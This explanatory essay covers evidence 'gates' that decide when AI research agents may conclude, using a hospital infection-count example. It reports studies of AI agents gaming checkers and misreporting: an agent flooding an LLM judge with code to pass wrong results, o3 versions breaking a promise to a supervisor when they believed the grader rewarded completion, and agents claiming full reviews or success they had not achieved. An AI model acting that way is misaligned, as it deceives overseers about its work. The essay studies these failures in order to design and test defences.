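CaRT's tests can't settle the question, because Liu, Qu and colleagues removed conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%. An abstention can also hide a different failure. *KARL* (2026) describes a trained agent that stopped after 13 searches and refused to answer, although it had retrieved all the evidence it needed and only had to do a calculation.

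### How does training compare with a gate?

Training makes each run cheaper than using a gate, because the agent needs no extra calls to a reviewer and may make fewer searches. But the training itself costs money, and someone may have to repeat it for each new model. A gate can also work with a commercial model that the developer can't retrain.

Neither training nor gates transfer automatically to new tasks. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained resisted false claims roughly as well when it used two search engines it had never used before, but it was still answering short questions from Wikipedia. Switching to a question about one hospital's figures is a much bigger change than switching search engines. Gates are limited too, because EVD-Harness needs a medical reference and Evidence-Carrying Termination needs a contract for each task.

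A gate's decision is easier to inspect than a trained agent's. CaRT writes a reason before it stops, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons in CaRT's training data after being told the decisions. CaRT may therefore have learned to justify decisions convincingly, and the reason it gives may not be why it stopped. By contrast, Liu authorises a stop with a program that anyone can rerun on the same log.

A developer can also train a monitor instead of the agent. *StopLoss* (2026) trains one on an agent's past runs. The monitor reads the last three actions and their results, then ends the run if failure looks likely enough. Its training labels depend on whether each run succeeded, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

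Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for combining training with an external check. They added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection that still contained the true source. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with their training, with a filter that discards suspicious passages, and with both.

| | Right answers that changed to the false one | Accuracy with the false copies |
|---|---|---|
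| Neither | 59% | 5.5% |
| Filter only | 23% | 9.4% |
| Training only | 29% | 16.7% |
| Both | 13% | 19.0% |

The filter was slightly better at keeping the false claim out, but it can only remove pages the agent has already retrieved. Training improved accuracy more because it taught the agent to search past the copies for the true source. Even with both, the agent answered fewer than one in five questions correctly.

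### Learning to satisfy the checker

A developer might combine the two more directly by using the gate's verdict as the reward. The model would then learn to produce whatever the gate accepts, including wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. This happened during the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a test for AI agents, when an agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, which then approved wrong results. Adding a check on style fixed that exploit.

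A model can also learn a more general habit of pleasing its grader. This is hard to detect because aiming for a good grade and aiming to do the task produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse.

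They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With the early version, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy broke it 24% of the time. With the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a reward than the early version's did.

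These were coding agents under artificial conditions, so the numbers don't predict how often a research agent would do the same. But the result suggests that training an agent against its own gate is risky. If the gate requires a quotation from the laboratory's records, training could teach the hospital's agent either to investigate the laboratory or to find any sentence containing a date and the word "laboratory", since a careless checker would accept both.

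A checker validated before training can also stop working during training, even if the model doesn't learn to game it. When Cheng and colleagues left their predictor of reliance on evidence unchanged, it was only slightly better than chance by training step 150, because the model's internal states had changed. Refitting it every 25 steps kept it accurate.

It is safer to train the agent with one checker and use another, whose verdicts never enter the training, to decide whether the agent may commit to a conclusion. The second checker should also work differently, for example by comparing the agent's date with the laboratory's own log, since two language models may accept the same bad argument. The developer must also avoid training many versions and keeping the one that passes the second checker most often, because that would fit the agent to the second checker too.

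## How should a gate be specified?

A checker can only apply the rules it has. Before the hospital's agent starts work, someone has to decide which of its conclusions need checking, what evidence to require, who will judge it, and what the agent should do if the evidence doesn't exist.

### Which conclusions to check

A gate makes sense for a conclusion that later work will depend on and that the agent is unlikely to revisit. The hospital's agent should therefore pass a gate before it rules out an explanation, names a cause or recommends an action. It can choose its next search or adopt a working hypothesis without a gate, because it can easily drop either. Checking every step takes too much effort and blocks good work.

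An agent should have to pass a gate before it rules out an explanation, because readers can't see it do so. If the agent dismisses the laboratory as an explanation in its third step, a checker that reads only the final report may not notice.

### Who writes the criteria?

The agent should not write its own criteria. Fischer and colleagues apply this rule to the code-writing part of their research assistant. They expect that if it also wrote the tests, it would weaken them until its code passed. At the hospital, the managers can write the criteria with an infection specialist. Someone who asks an agent a dozen questions a day won't write criteria for each one, but a separate model could draft them from the question alone for the user to correct.

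The criteria should be set before the search begins. Managers who had already read the news story would probably ask for details of the outbreak rather than the date of the test change. But nobody can foresee everything the agent will find. Choubey and colleagues allow a fixed number of revisions before freezing their research plan. A gate needs a stricter rule, because the agent could finish sooner by loosening the criteria. The agent may add a question or an explanation at any time, but only a person may remove one.

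### What should the criteria require?

| Requirement | Hospital example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to each sub-question | When did the laboratory change its test? | Concluding without a decisive fact |
| Named rivals | Outbreak, new test, new reporting rule, faulty batch of tests | Considering only one explanation |
| Discriminating evidence against each rival | Repeat the old test on March's samples | Relying on facts that fit every explanation |
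| The original record, or two independent origins, for each decisive fact | The laboratory's own log | Treating copies as confirmation |
| A search for contrary evidence | Before blaming the new test, look for patients on one ward with the same strain | Looking only for support |
| Matching dates and scope | The whole hospital, February and March | Using figures for another ward or month |

Agents often fail the requirement about origins. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao et al., 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them, the cited pages that seemed to confirm one another traced back to the same origin.

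Copies can also mislead a checker. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested language models on false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose less, and the rise could be due to chance. When a note explained that the reports were reprints, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected true ones. Showing the models only one report from each group of copies worked better. In a simulated news stream, this reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most about four points.

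Simply counting sources did badly in the same simulation. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. A rule requiring two separate origins accepted only half of the true claims, because the other half had a single origin. The table therefore accepts an original record as an alternative.

Software can't reliably recognise a shared origin either. Metales and colleagues compared the names and figures in pairs of articles. This method caught 91% of articles that phi4 had reworded, but only 17% of real articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add their own details. It is safest to check a decisive fact against the original record. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) relies on a claim only after confirming it at its source. It outperformed four other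 checkers on 2,586 human-labelled criteria with each of eight underlying models.

### Who should check?

Code should check whatever it can, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that were small enough to read in full. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A program can find such gaps by checking the log of what the agent opened.

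Code can't easily judge whether a fact favours one explanation over another. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), models label the evidence by majority vote of three, and fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict. Anyone reviewing a rejection can then see which label caused it and correct that label.

A model that checks an agent's work should not be told the agent's conclusion beforehand. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave checkers tools to inspect an agent's work, along with a false note that an expert had already judged it. With the note, checkers got up to 40% of the verdicts wrong that they had got right without it. Two Claude models usually investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Asking a checker to look for a particular fault had much less effect than asserting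 that the fault was there. The hospital's checker should therefore receive the question, the possible causes and the evidence, and decide which cause the evidence best supports. Code can then compare its answer with the agent's.

A person should check conclusions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. If the answer only goes into a monthly summary, the managers can correct it the next month, but if it would lead them to end isolation on a transplant ward, the criteria should be stricter and a specialist should approve it. The managers should be just as careful before throwing away March's samples, because that would destroy evidence that could reveal a mistake.

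### How can a run end?

| Exit | When to use it | What the managers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Conclude | The evidence meets every criterion | "The new test caused the rise." |
| Conclude provisionally | Sound evidence favours one cause, gaps remain, and a mistake would be easy to correct | "The cause was probably the new test. The effect of the reporting rule is unknown." |
| Continue | A gap remains and the agent has an untried source for it | No report yet |
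| Abstain | Nothing useful is left to try and no cause stands out | "The surviving records do not identify the cause." |
| Refer to a person | A mistake would be serious, or the agent lacks the necessary access | The evidence so far and a list of gaps |

Suppose the gate could only return "conclude" or "continue", and the laboratory never recorded when it changed its test. No search could find the date, so the gate would return "continue" until the budget ran out.

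Repeated attempts also give a fallible checker more chances to make a mistake, just as repeated significance tests produce more false positives. If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of wrongly passing at least one in twenty. A program that always returns the same result for the same evidence avoids this problem, but an agent might still misrepresent its evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that if everything the agent retrieved has one origin, it cannot truthfully meet a requirement for two origins.

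A rejection does not prove that the missing evidence cannot be obtained, so Liu uses a separate rule to decide whether it can. Fischer and colleagues' code-writing component stops after three repair attempts, or immediately if the same error returns. The system in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) allows a limited number of retries and then escalates the case.

Giving the agent an explicit option to abstain also helps. Fischer and colleagues cite work by Machcha and colleagues, who found that such an option made a large difference on medical questions, while a larger model or a cleverer prompt made almost none.

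### A gate for the hospital

This gate combines the criteria and the exits:

```
CONTRACT (written before the search)
  question   Why did recorded infections double in March?
  scope      whole hospital, February and March
  causes     outbreak, new test, new reporting rule, faulty batch
  must_know  date of the test change
             March count under the old reporting rule
             patients with symptoms in each month
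             result of the old test on March's samples
  stakes     HIGH if the answer could change patient care, else LOW

GATE(claim, log, rejections)
  gaps = []
  for each item in must_know:
    if log has no answer: add item to gaps
  for each cause except claim:
    if log has no fact that fits claim but hardly fits cause:
      add "evidence against " + cause to gaps
  for each fact used above:
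    if log has neither its original record nor two independent origins:
      add "origin of " + fact to gaps
    if its dates or wards do not match scope:
      add "scope of " + fact to gaps
  if log has no search for evidence against claim:
    add "contrary search" to gaps
  if claim leaves much of the rise unexplained:
    add "other causes" to gaps

  if gaps is empty:
    if stakes are HIGH: get a specialist's approval
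    return CONCLUDE
  if rejections < 3 and a gap has an untried source:
    return CONTINUE(gaps)
  if stakes are HIGH:
    return REFER TO A PERSON(gaps)
  if facts with sound origins favour claim over every other cause:
    return CONCLUDE PROVISIONALLY(gaps)
  return ABSTAIN(gaps)
```

Suppose the hospital recorded 24 infections in February and 48 in March, and the managers want the cause for a monthly summary, so the stakes are low. The agent names the new test and submits this evidence:

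| Fact | Origin | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory introduced the new test on 1 March | Laboratory log | – |
| The old test finds 25 infections in March's samples | Laboratory results | Outbreak |
| 23 patients had symptoms in February and 24 in March | Patient charts | Outbreak |
| Under the old reporting rule, staff would still have recorded 47 of the 48 cases | Ward records | New reporting rule |
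| A second laboratory confirms 22 of the 23 infections that only the new test found | Second laboratory | Faulty batch |

The file contains answers to all four questions, taken from original records, and evidence against each rival explanation. The log also shows that the agent looked for patients on one ward with the same strain and found none. With the old test, the count would have risen by only one, so the new test accounts for 23 of the 24 extra cases. The gate returns "conclude". If the old test had found 38 infections, the new test would account for only 10 of the extra cases, and the gate would send the agent to look for other causes.

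In another file, the agent blames an outbreak and cites three news sites. All three report that patients with symptoms doubled, that the laboratory kept its old test until April, and that the reporting rule made no difference. These facts are enough to answer every question, and they count against every rival explanation. The agent also searched for contrary evidence and found none.

But all three articles copy a press release from a company that sells disinfection equipment. Each fact therefore has one origin and no original record, so the gate returns "continue" and requests the laboratory's log. The log shows that the test changed on 1 March. A rule requiring three sources would have let the agent report an outbreak. If the laboratory refused to release its log and the agent had nothing else to try, the gate would return "abstain".

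This works only if the agent's log records the press release as the origin. If an article doesn't give its source for a fact, the gate should treat the origin as unknown and not count the article as independent.

### What if the list or the checker is wrong?

Suppose the true cause was a faulty batch, which nobody had listed in the contract. The old test would still find 25 infections, the number of patients with symptoms would still be flat, and the gate would wrongly approve the new test as the cause. The gate's check for an unexplained rise would not catch the error, because a more sensitive test would seem to account for nearly all the extra cases.

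The best remedy is to have several people or models list possible causes before the search, without seeing each other's lists. The final report should also name the causes the agent considered, so that a laboratory technician can point out any that are missing. Neither measure guarantees a complete list.

A checker can also make the same mistake as the agent. *StateAct* (2026) tested a checker for agents that operate a computer. The checker saw only the task and the finished work, not the agent's explanation, but still passed 68 of 76 imperfect results. In most of these cases, it misread the source the same way the agent had. So hiding the agent's explanation from the checker is not enough when both can misread the same source.

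That checker was still worth having, because eight of its nine final rejections were correct. Agents fully completed 29 of 108 tasks with it and 25 without it, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

More checkers do not help much if they all see the same evidence. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared an information feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses one model as both agent and checker. When several attempts disagree on a claim, it investigates the claim, and when they agree, it still tests the claim against evidence. At the hospital, a result from a second laboratory would be more useful than a second model's opinion of the first result.

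### Can an agent game the criteria?

An agent can satisfy criteria without doing what their writer intended. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to produce answers that met checklists. When a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, marked a criterion as newly met in a medical answer, three stronger models all rejected that judgment 39% of the time early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion.

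A stronger checker didn't solve the problem. Judges that used the medical checklists preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions, but judges without them preferred the untrained model's on 78%. About 90% of the checklists' weight went to including something, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more false claims.

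Agents that encounter a gate only while doing a task have less opportunity to learn such tricks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant gaming in two research projects. The agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results, although some collaborators thought they settled on those results too early. But the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests claimed to have read files they never opened, even though they had not been instructed to cheat.

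At the hospital, an agent could meet the requirement to search for contrary evidence by typing "evidence against an outbreak" and opening nothing. The gate should require the agent to name a result that would refute its claim, then check the log to confirm that the agent looked for it. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) similarly lets an agent report success only after the relevant check has run and passed. Agents falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs with this gate, compared with 8.10% and 25.05% under two other systems.

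A stronger checker can also review a sample of the conclusions the gate has passed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of criteria that one judge accepts but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. If that share rises, agents may be learning to exploit the first judge.

Agents may also try to loosen the criteria during a run. If the hospital's agent can't find the date of the test change, it might replace that question with "information about testing". Liu's program rejects an answer if a digital fingerprint shows that the task description has changed. A person may still have a good reason to remove a criterion, for example if the hospital never kept the relevant records, but the report should list the change.

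### Why a total score is a bad gate

Suppose a gate has ten criteria and requires the agent to meet eight. The agent could skip the laboratory's log and still pass by meeting easier criteria, such as summarizing hospital hygiene.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much harm this can do when a model trains on such a score. On medical questions, the model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' separate criteria for whether it made the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Grouping the same checklist items, and giving credit only when the model met every item in a group, recovered about a third of the loss.

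The hospital's gate therefore requires every item. In one example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet but declared itself finished after eight. The checker sent it back until all 21 were there. Requiring everything can sharply reduce the number of passes. When Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to 84 results that a benchmark had recorded as passes, only 19 passed all four.

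Every mandatory item adds a chance of rejecting a sound conclusion. If each of ten items wrongly fails 3% of the time, independently of the others, the gate will reject about 26% of sound conclusions. The contract should make only the decisive items mandatory and let the agent report gaps in the others. The checker should judge each item separately, so that an answer that meets only half of a requirement is less likely to pass.

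### Do stronger models need gates?

Gates might become unnecessary or even harmful as models improve. Choubey and colleagues' system raised GPT-4.1's score on DeepResearch Bench by nearly 18 points, but the newer GPT-5.1's by only about two. On their sales reports, the share of highly actionable answers was nine points lower with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-4.1. Fischer and colleagues also cite AstaBench, a test of scientific agents on which three specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with the models their developers built them around.

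This is good evidence against dictating how a strong model should work. These systems prescribe much of the research process, including its steps and tools, while a gate only has to specify what evidence must exist before a conclusion goes out. Strong models still fail such requirements. Claude Fable 5 had the best record of the twelve models that Smyth and colleagues tested, but it read at least part of every file in only 47 of 100 runs, and 40 of its other 53 reports were misleading. All ten false reports that passed Deng's gate came from the strongest of the three models tested. Ten is a small number, but the result gives no reason to exempt strong models.

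Fixed criteria can still get in the way of an unexpected discovery. Suppose the agent finds that a new computer system entered every March case twice. The contract doesn't mention this cause, and repeating the old test on March's samples would now waste time. The agent can add double entry to the list and investigate it without permission, but only a person can remove the test from the contract. That delays a correct answer, though probably by less time than it would take to undo a false report of an outbreak.

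The hospital could drop any instructions about which databases to search first if it later switches to a stronger model, but it should still require the laboratory's own log.

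## How should a gate be tested?

The hospital's managers can find out whether their gate is worth having by running the agent with and without it on questions whose answers they already know. They need to measure how often the agent answers as well as how accurate it is, because a gate can reduce wrong answers just by making the agent answer less often. They also need to know whether any improvement came from the gate's criteria or just from the extra work the agent does after a rejection.

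### What to measure

Most of the measures below follow definitions by Feng and colleagues. For each of *N* tasks, *t\** is the sufficiency point and *τ* is the step at which the agent commits, with *τ* = ∞ if it never does.

| Measure | Formula | How to score well on it with a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment rate | Tasks with *τ* < *t\**, divided by *N* | Never answer |
| Late commitment rate | Tasks with *τ* > *t\**, divided by *N* | Answer at once |
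| Share answered | Answers divided by *N* | Guess when unsure |
| Accuracy among answered cases | Right answers divided by all answers | Answer only the easiest question |
| Calibration error | See below | Make useless searches, then answer too early |
| Cost | Average searches, time or money per task | Answer from memory |

A gate that never opens allows no premature answers, so the premature rate means little without the late rate. Here the late rate includes tasks the agent never answers. Feng and colleagues count those tasks separately, which is better if a missing answer does more harm than a late one.

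The timing measures also don't capture whether an early answer was right. Without EVD-Harness, 64% of Qwen3.8-27B's early answers were wrong. With it, the model answered early much less often, and 33% of its early answers were wrong. The gate therefore cut wrong early answers by a larger proportion than it cut the premature rate.

Shao and colleagues combine both timing errors in one number, the calibration error. They call the evidence at each step poor (*E* = 0), partial (*E* = 1) or good (*E* = 2). An ideal agent answers with probability π(*k*), which is 1 if *k* = 2 and 0 otherwise. The error for one run is

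Σₖ P(*E* = *k*) × |P(answer | *E* = *k*) − π(*k*)|

and the final score is the average over all runs. Within a run, this works out as the share of steps at which the agent either answered without good evidence or had good evidence and didn't answer.

An agent can lower this score by wasting time. If the hospital's agent blames an outbreak after one step, its only decision is wrong and its error is 1. If it makes nine useless searches before giving the same answer, one decision in ten is wrong and its error is 0.1. Agents that behave very differently can also get similar scores. In the first version of SeekBench, trained agents answered without good evidence far less often than the ordinary model, but their calibration error was 0.309 and the ordinary model's was 0.329.

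### How bad is each kind of mistake?

A gate usually trades one kind of error for another, so the managers have to decide how much worse a premature answer is than a late one. For example, they might test 100 tasks and count each late commitment as one unit of harm.

| | Premature | Late | Total if a premature error costs 10 | Total if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 30 | 5 | 305 | 35 |
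| Gate | 10 | 30 | 130 | 40 |

The gate prevents 20 premature errors and causes 25 late ones, so it breaks even when a premature error is 25/20, or 1.25, times as bad as a late one. It is clearly worth using if a premature error is ten times as bad, and not worth using if the two are equally bad.

In Liu's second experiment, the language-model critic prevented 22 of the existing controller's 40 unsupported answers but left 50 runs without an answer. It was better than the controller only if an unsupported answer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missing one. Evidence-Carrying Termination prevented all 40 and left 35 runs without an answer, so it was slightly better than the controller even if the two failures are equally bad.

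The managers should choose the ratio before they see any results, or they may pick one that favours the gate they have already paid for. They should also count the time the gate takes to run. If it adds ten minutes to each task, 100 tasks take nearly 17 hours longer.

### Five versions of the agent

Comparing a gated agent with an ungated one shows whether the full set of changes helps, but not why. A better experiment runs five versions of the agent on the same tasks, with the same model and tools.

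| Version | What happens when the agent tries to conclude |
|---|---|
| No gate | Its answer goes out. |
| Budget-matched control | It first uses as much extra search and computation as the gated agent, without any check. |
| Sham gate | The gate sends it back as often as the real one would, but has no criteria and gives no reasons. |
| Real gate | The gate checks the evidence and lists any gaps. |
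| Ideal gate | The gate opens at the sufficiency point, which the researchers have marked in advance. |

The budget-matched control shows how much the agent gains from extra work alone. The difference between that control and the sham gate measures the effect of rejection, since an agent may take a rejection as a hint that its answer was wrong and abandon a correct one. The difference between the sham gate and the real one measures the value of the criteria and the list of gaps, which the managers most need to know. The ideal gate shows how much the agent could still gain from better timing.

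Researchers can build the sham gate by pairing each of its runs with a run of the real gate on the same task and copying the number and position of the rejections. After each rejection, the agent sees only "Your conclusion was not accepted. Continue." Another version could apply the real criteria but withhold the list of gaps, which would show whether the gate helps through the timing of its rejections or through the list. If researchers can run only three versions, they should keep no gate, the sham gate and the real one, because the sham also makes the agent do extra work and so controls for the effect of that work.

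*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a sham gate. GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who had up to four conditions at once. The researchers made it continue past the point where it would have stopped, for up to twenty questions, and checked its working list of diagnoses after each one. After twenty questions it had found an average of 1.3 conditions in patients with two, 1.4 in patients with three and 1.9 in patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, so the list matched the true set no better than it had when the model would first have stopped.

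In MedEVM, by contrast, a sham gate would probably have improved accuracy, because the next observation arrives whatever the model does. A gate tested only on tasks like this hasn't been shown to help an agent that must find its own evidence.

Kesmen and colleagues also tested finding evidence separately from using it. They compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions and learned less from each. It still did worse than the tree when given the tree's evidence, so better questions would have solved only part of its problem. The managers could run a similar test by giving the ungated agent the evidence that the gated agent collected. If both agents reach the same conclusions, the gate helped mainly by getting the agent to find that evidence.

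The ideal gate sets an upper limit only on the gains from better timing. Across all of MedEVM, Feng and colleagues' ideal gate raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 7.9 points, while EVD-Harness, which also supplied a medical reference, raised it by 25.5. For a fair comparison, all five versions should have the same reference material and answer format.

### Changing the evidence

A gate that works on ordinary tasks may still fail when the evidence is misleading or missing. The managers can test for this by making several versions of the same task.

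| Version of the March question | Change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Names the new test |
| Reordered | The laboratory's log comes first and the news story last | Names the new test |
| Planted false source | One added page says the laboratory kept its old test until April | Checks the log and names the new test |
| Decisive fact removed | Nobody repeated the old test on March's samples | Reports the gap and concludes provisionally at most |
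| No answer | The relevant records and samples no longer exist | Abstains |

A test should compare each altered task with its original, as *DRNoise* does. If an agent solves the original but adopts the false answer once the task includes a false page, it has shown that it could solve the task without that page. If it fails the original too, the false page may not be the cause. Removing the decisive fact tests whether the agent was relying on it.

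Almost any change to the text can affect a model, so the test also needs harmless changes. Feng and colleagues added either a repeat of an earlier finding or an irrelevant remark, such as "The weather is sunny today," to the same partial case. Neither contained new medical information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Researchers who plant a false page should therefore plant a harmless one in another copy of the task, and run the unchanged task several times to measure how much the results vary without any change.

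Anyone testing a gate with false evidence also has to make sure that the evidence doesn't change the right answer. Feng and colleagues wrote misleading findings for all 1,050 cases and had three models review the altered versions. All three agreed in only 553 cases that the sufficiency point was still valid, and the researchers chose 318 of these for the experiment.

Benchmarks often leave out questions with no answer. Shao and colleagues removed questions such as "Who developed the CPU?", on which search agents received full marks for speculating while a stronger model explained why it couldn't answer. This avoids rewarding guesses, but it also removes questions on which abstention is correct. Presacan and colleagues kept psychiatric notes that didn't support a diagnosis, but these made up only about 9% of their 1,048 cases, or roughly 94. With that many cases, a measured error rate of 60%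 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A test of a gate should include more tasks on which abstention is correct, and count both unwarranted answers and unwarranted abstentions.

### Who decides when the evidence was sufficient?

The timing measures and the ideal gate depend on the accuracy of the sufficiency points. For MedEVM, Feng and colleagues began this stage with 7,472 questions. They kept only the 1,810 for which three models marked exactly the same point and which passed the quality checks that followed, and the benchmark uses 1,050 of those. This selection favours clear-cut cases, such as those in which one biopsy result settles the diagnosis. A gate may do worse on the discarded cases, where it is hard to say when the evidence became sufficient.

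Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 of the cases, and the majority judged 94% of them accurately labelled. Their judgements of the sufficiency point typically varied by less than one observation. These results are reassuring, but the reviewers were assessing a point that the models had already proposed, which may have anchored them.

Experts working independently disagree more. Two psychiatrists labelled every note for Presacan and colleagues and agreed on whether it contained enough evidence in 90.4% of cases. Because most notes did, the psychiatrists would have agreed on about 76% by chance. Their score on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.593. A different correction, less sensitive to such lopsided data, gives 0.874. A senior psychiatrist settled the disagreements without knowing who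 had given which label.

When both psychiatrists thought a note was sufficient for a diagnosis, they agreed on the earliest sufficient section 94.1% of the time. This is easier than agreeing on one of 26 observations, because each note had at most five sections. When the psychiatrists disagreed, the researchers used the earlier section, which makes fewer diagnoses count as premature and more count as late.

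Models were also less accurate on cases where the psychiatrists had disagreed about the evidence or the diagnosis, so dropping disputed cases would make a system look better. It is fairer to keep them and record the range of points at which the experts would commit. A commitment is then premature if it comes before the earliest point, late if it comes after the latest, and disputed in between. Feng and colleagues similarly allowed two turns of leeway on either side of their label, and EVD-Harness still reduced Qwen3.8-27B's early answers from 34% to 8%.

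### Reports with no single sufficiency point

In MedEVM, every model sees the evidence in the same order, so one label per case is enough. Research agents find evidence in different orders, and one may read the laboratory's log at step 3 and another at step 30. Researchers should therefore label the facts that a conclusion needs, then use each run's log to find the step by which the agent had read them all. If two sets of facts would each be enough, either should count.

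An open-ended report is also harder to test because it contains many conclusions. The hospital's report might cover what caused the rise, how many more patients were infected and whether to close a ward. The evidence for each conclusion could become sufficient at a different time, or never. The checklist that Choubey and colleagues used to score finished sales reports measures what a report covered, but not whether the agent settled each question too early. Researchers could use a similar list to label the evidence needed for each major conclusion, then measure the timing of each separately.

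Soudani and colleagues look for late commitment without labelling every step. After each round, they copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the agent to answer or say that it has no candidate. The original run continues undisturbed. In one run, the answer was available at round 8, but the agent continued to round 23.

The first right answer may be a lucky guess, as with the training methods that label searches as redundant. Soudani and colleagues also track the share of known relevant documents that the agent has retrieved. A test could exclude most lucky guesses by counting the evidence as sufficient only when the copy is right and the agent has read the decisive documents.

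### The checker should not mark its own work

If the same model acts as both the gate and the judge of the experiment, its mistakes can go undetected. For example, it might misread the laboratory's log and approve ten wrong reports. When it then scores those reports, it may misread the log again and count all ten as correct, so the gate would appear to have made no mistakes.

Several published tests have overlap of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the three models that marked the sufficiency points in MedEVM, and it was later tested against those points. Its timing was poor without EVD-Harness, so there is no sign that the overlap helped it, but a fresh set of labels would remove the doubt. Presacan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify responses as a diagnosis, a request for information or an abstention, and also tested GPT-5.4 itself. The risk there is smaller because the model only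 had to identify what each response did, and the researchers compared its classifications with those of three people on 149 responses.

Liu avoided the problem for the correct answers by having two independent programs calculate the answer to each task and admitting a task only if they agreed exactly. The hospital's managers can't calculate what caused a rise in infections, but they can use past cases that specialists have resolved. People who don't know which version produced a report should score at least a sample of the results.

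### How many tasks are enough?

Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because a task that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the next. Choubey and colleagues had 1,240 answers to score for each system, but these covered only ten customer accounts, with 124 questions about each. If a system happened to suit those ten accounts, asking more questions about them would not reveal it.

Liu's main analysis covers 22 tasks and doesn't treat runs of the same task as independent. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws 22 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each chosen task together and recalculates the result. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. Evidence-Carrying Termination reduced unsupported answers by 60.6 percentage points, with a range of 40.9 to 78.8. Treating the 66 runs with gaps as independent would have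 given a narrower range of about 49 to 72.

This method can't measure the uncertainty of a perfect score, since every draw from a set of zeros is zero. Evidence-Carrying Termination gave no unsupported answers in those 66 runs. If the runs were independent, its true rate of unsupported answers could still be as high as 4.4% (at 95% confidence). If runs of the same task always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 22 results, and the rate could be as high as 12.7%.

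The managers also need evidence that the gate doesn't block too many good reports. A non-inferiority test can provide it by setting the largest acceptable loss in advance and requiring the whole uncertainty range to be better than that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large loss. Liu set the limit at 10 percentage points. Supported answers rose by 3.8 points, with a range of 0.0 to 9.1, so the gate passed and would have passed a much stricter test. Ten points is a generous limit, because a hospital could then accept a gate that lost nine good reports in every hundred.

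### What the published studies leave out

| Study | Control for extra work | Sham gate | Ideal gate | Tasks where abstention is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Only on questions that give all the evidence at once | No | Yes, in a separate experiment | No |
| Liu | Partial | No | No | Yes, one of six task types |
| Choubey and colleagues | No, only the tools were the same | No | No | No |

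Liu's control is partial because he didn't set out to match the work each checker caused. But runs with the language-model critic averaged 2.34 decisions, compared with 1.99 for Evidence-Carrying Termination, and used the same number of extra tool calls. The critic still let through 18 unsupported answers, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference between the two checkers.

Two other studies had useful controls. Xu and colleagues used a control with roughly as much extra computation as their gate for coding agents, and Abaskohi and colleagues had DeepRewind calculate risks without acting on them. But neither control tested the effect of sending the agent back without a reason.

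The lack of a sham gate matters most in the study by Choubey and colleagues, because their completion criteria also led agents to search more. A sham gate would tell agents to continue just as often but give them no criteria, which would show how much of the benefit came from the extra searching. This control is easy to add if a gate already logs its rejections, because researchers only have to repeat the rejections at the same points and leave out the reasons.
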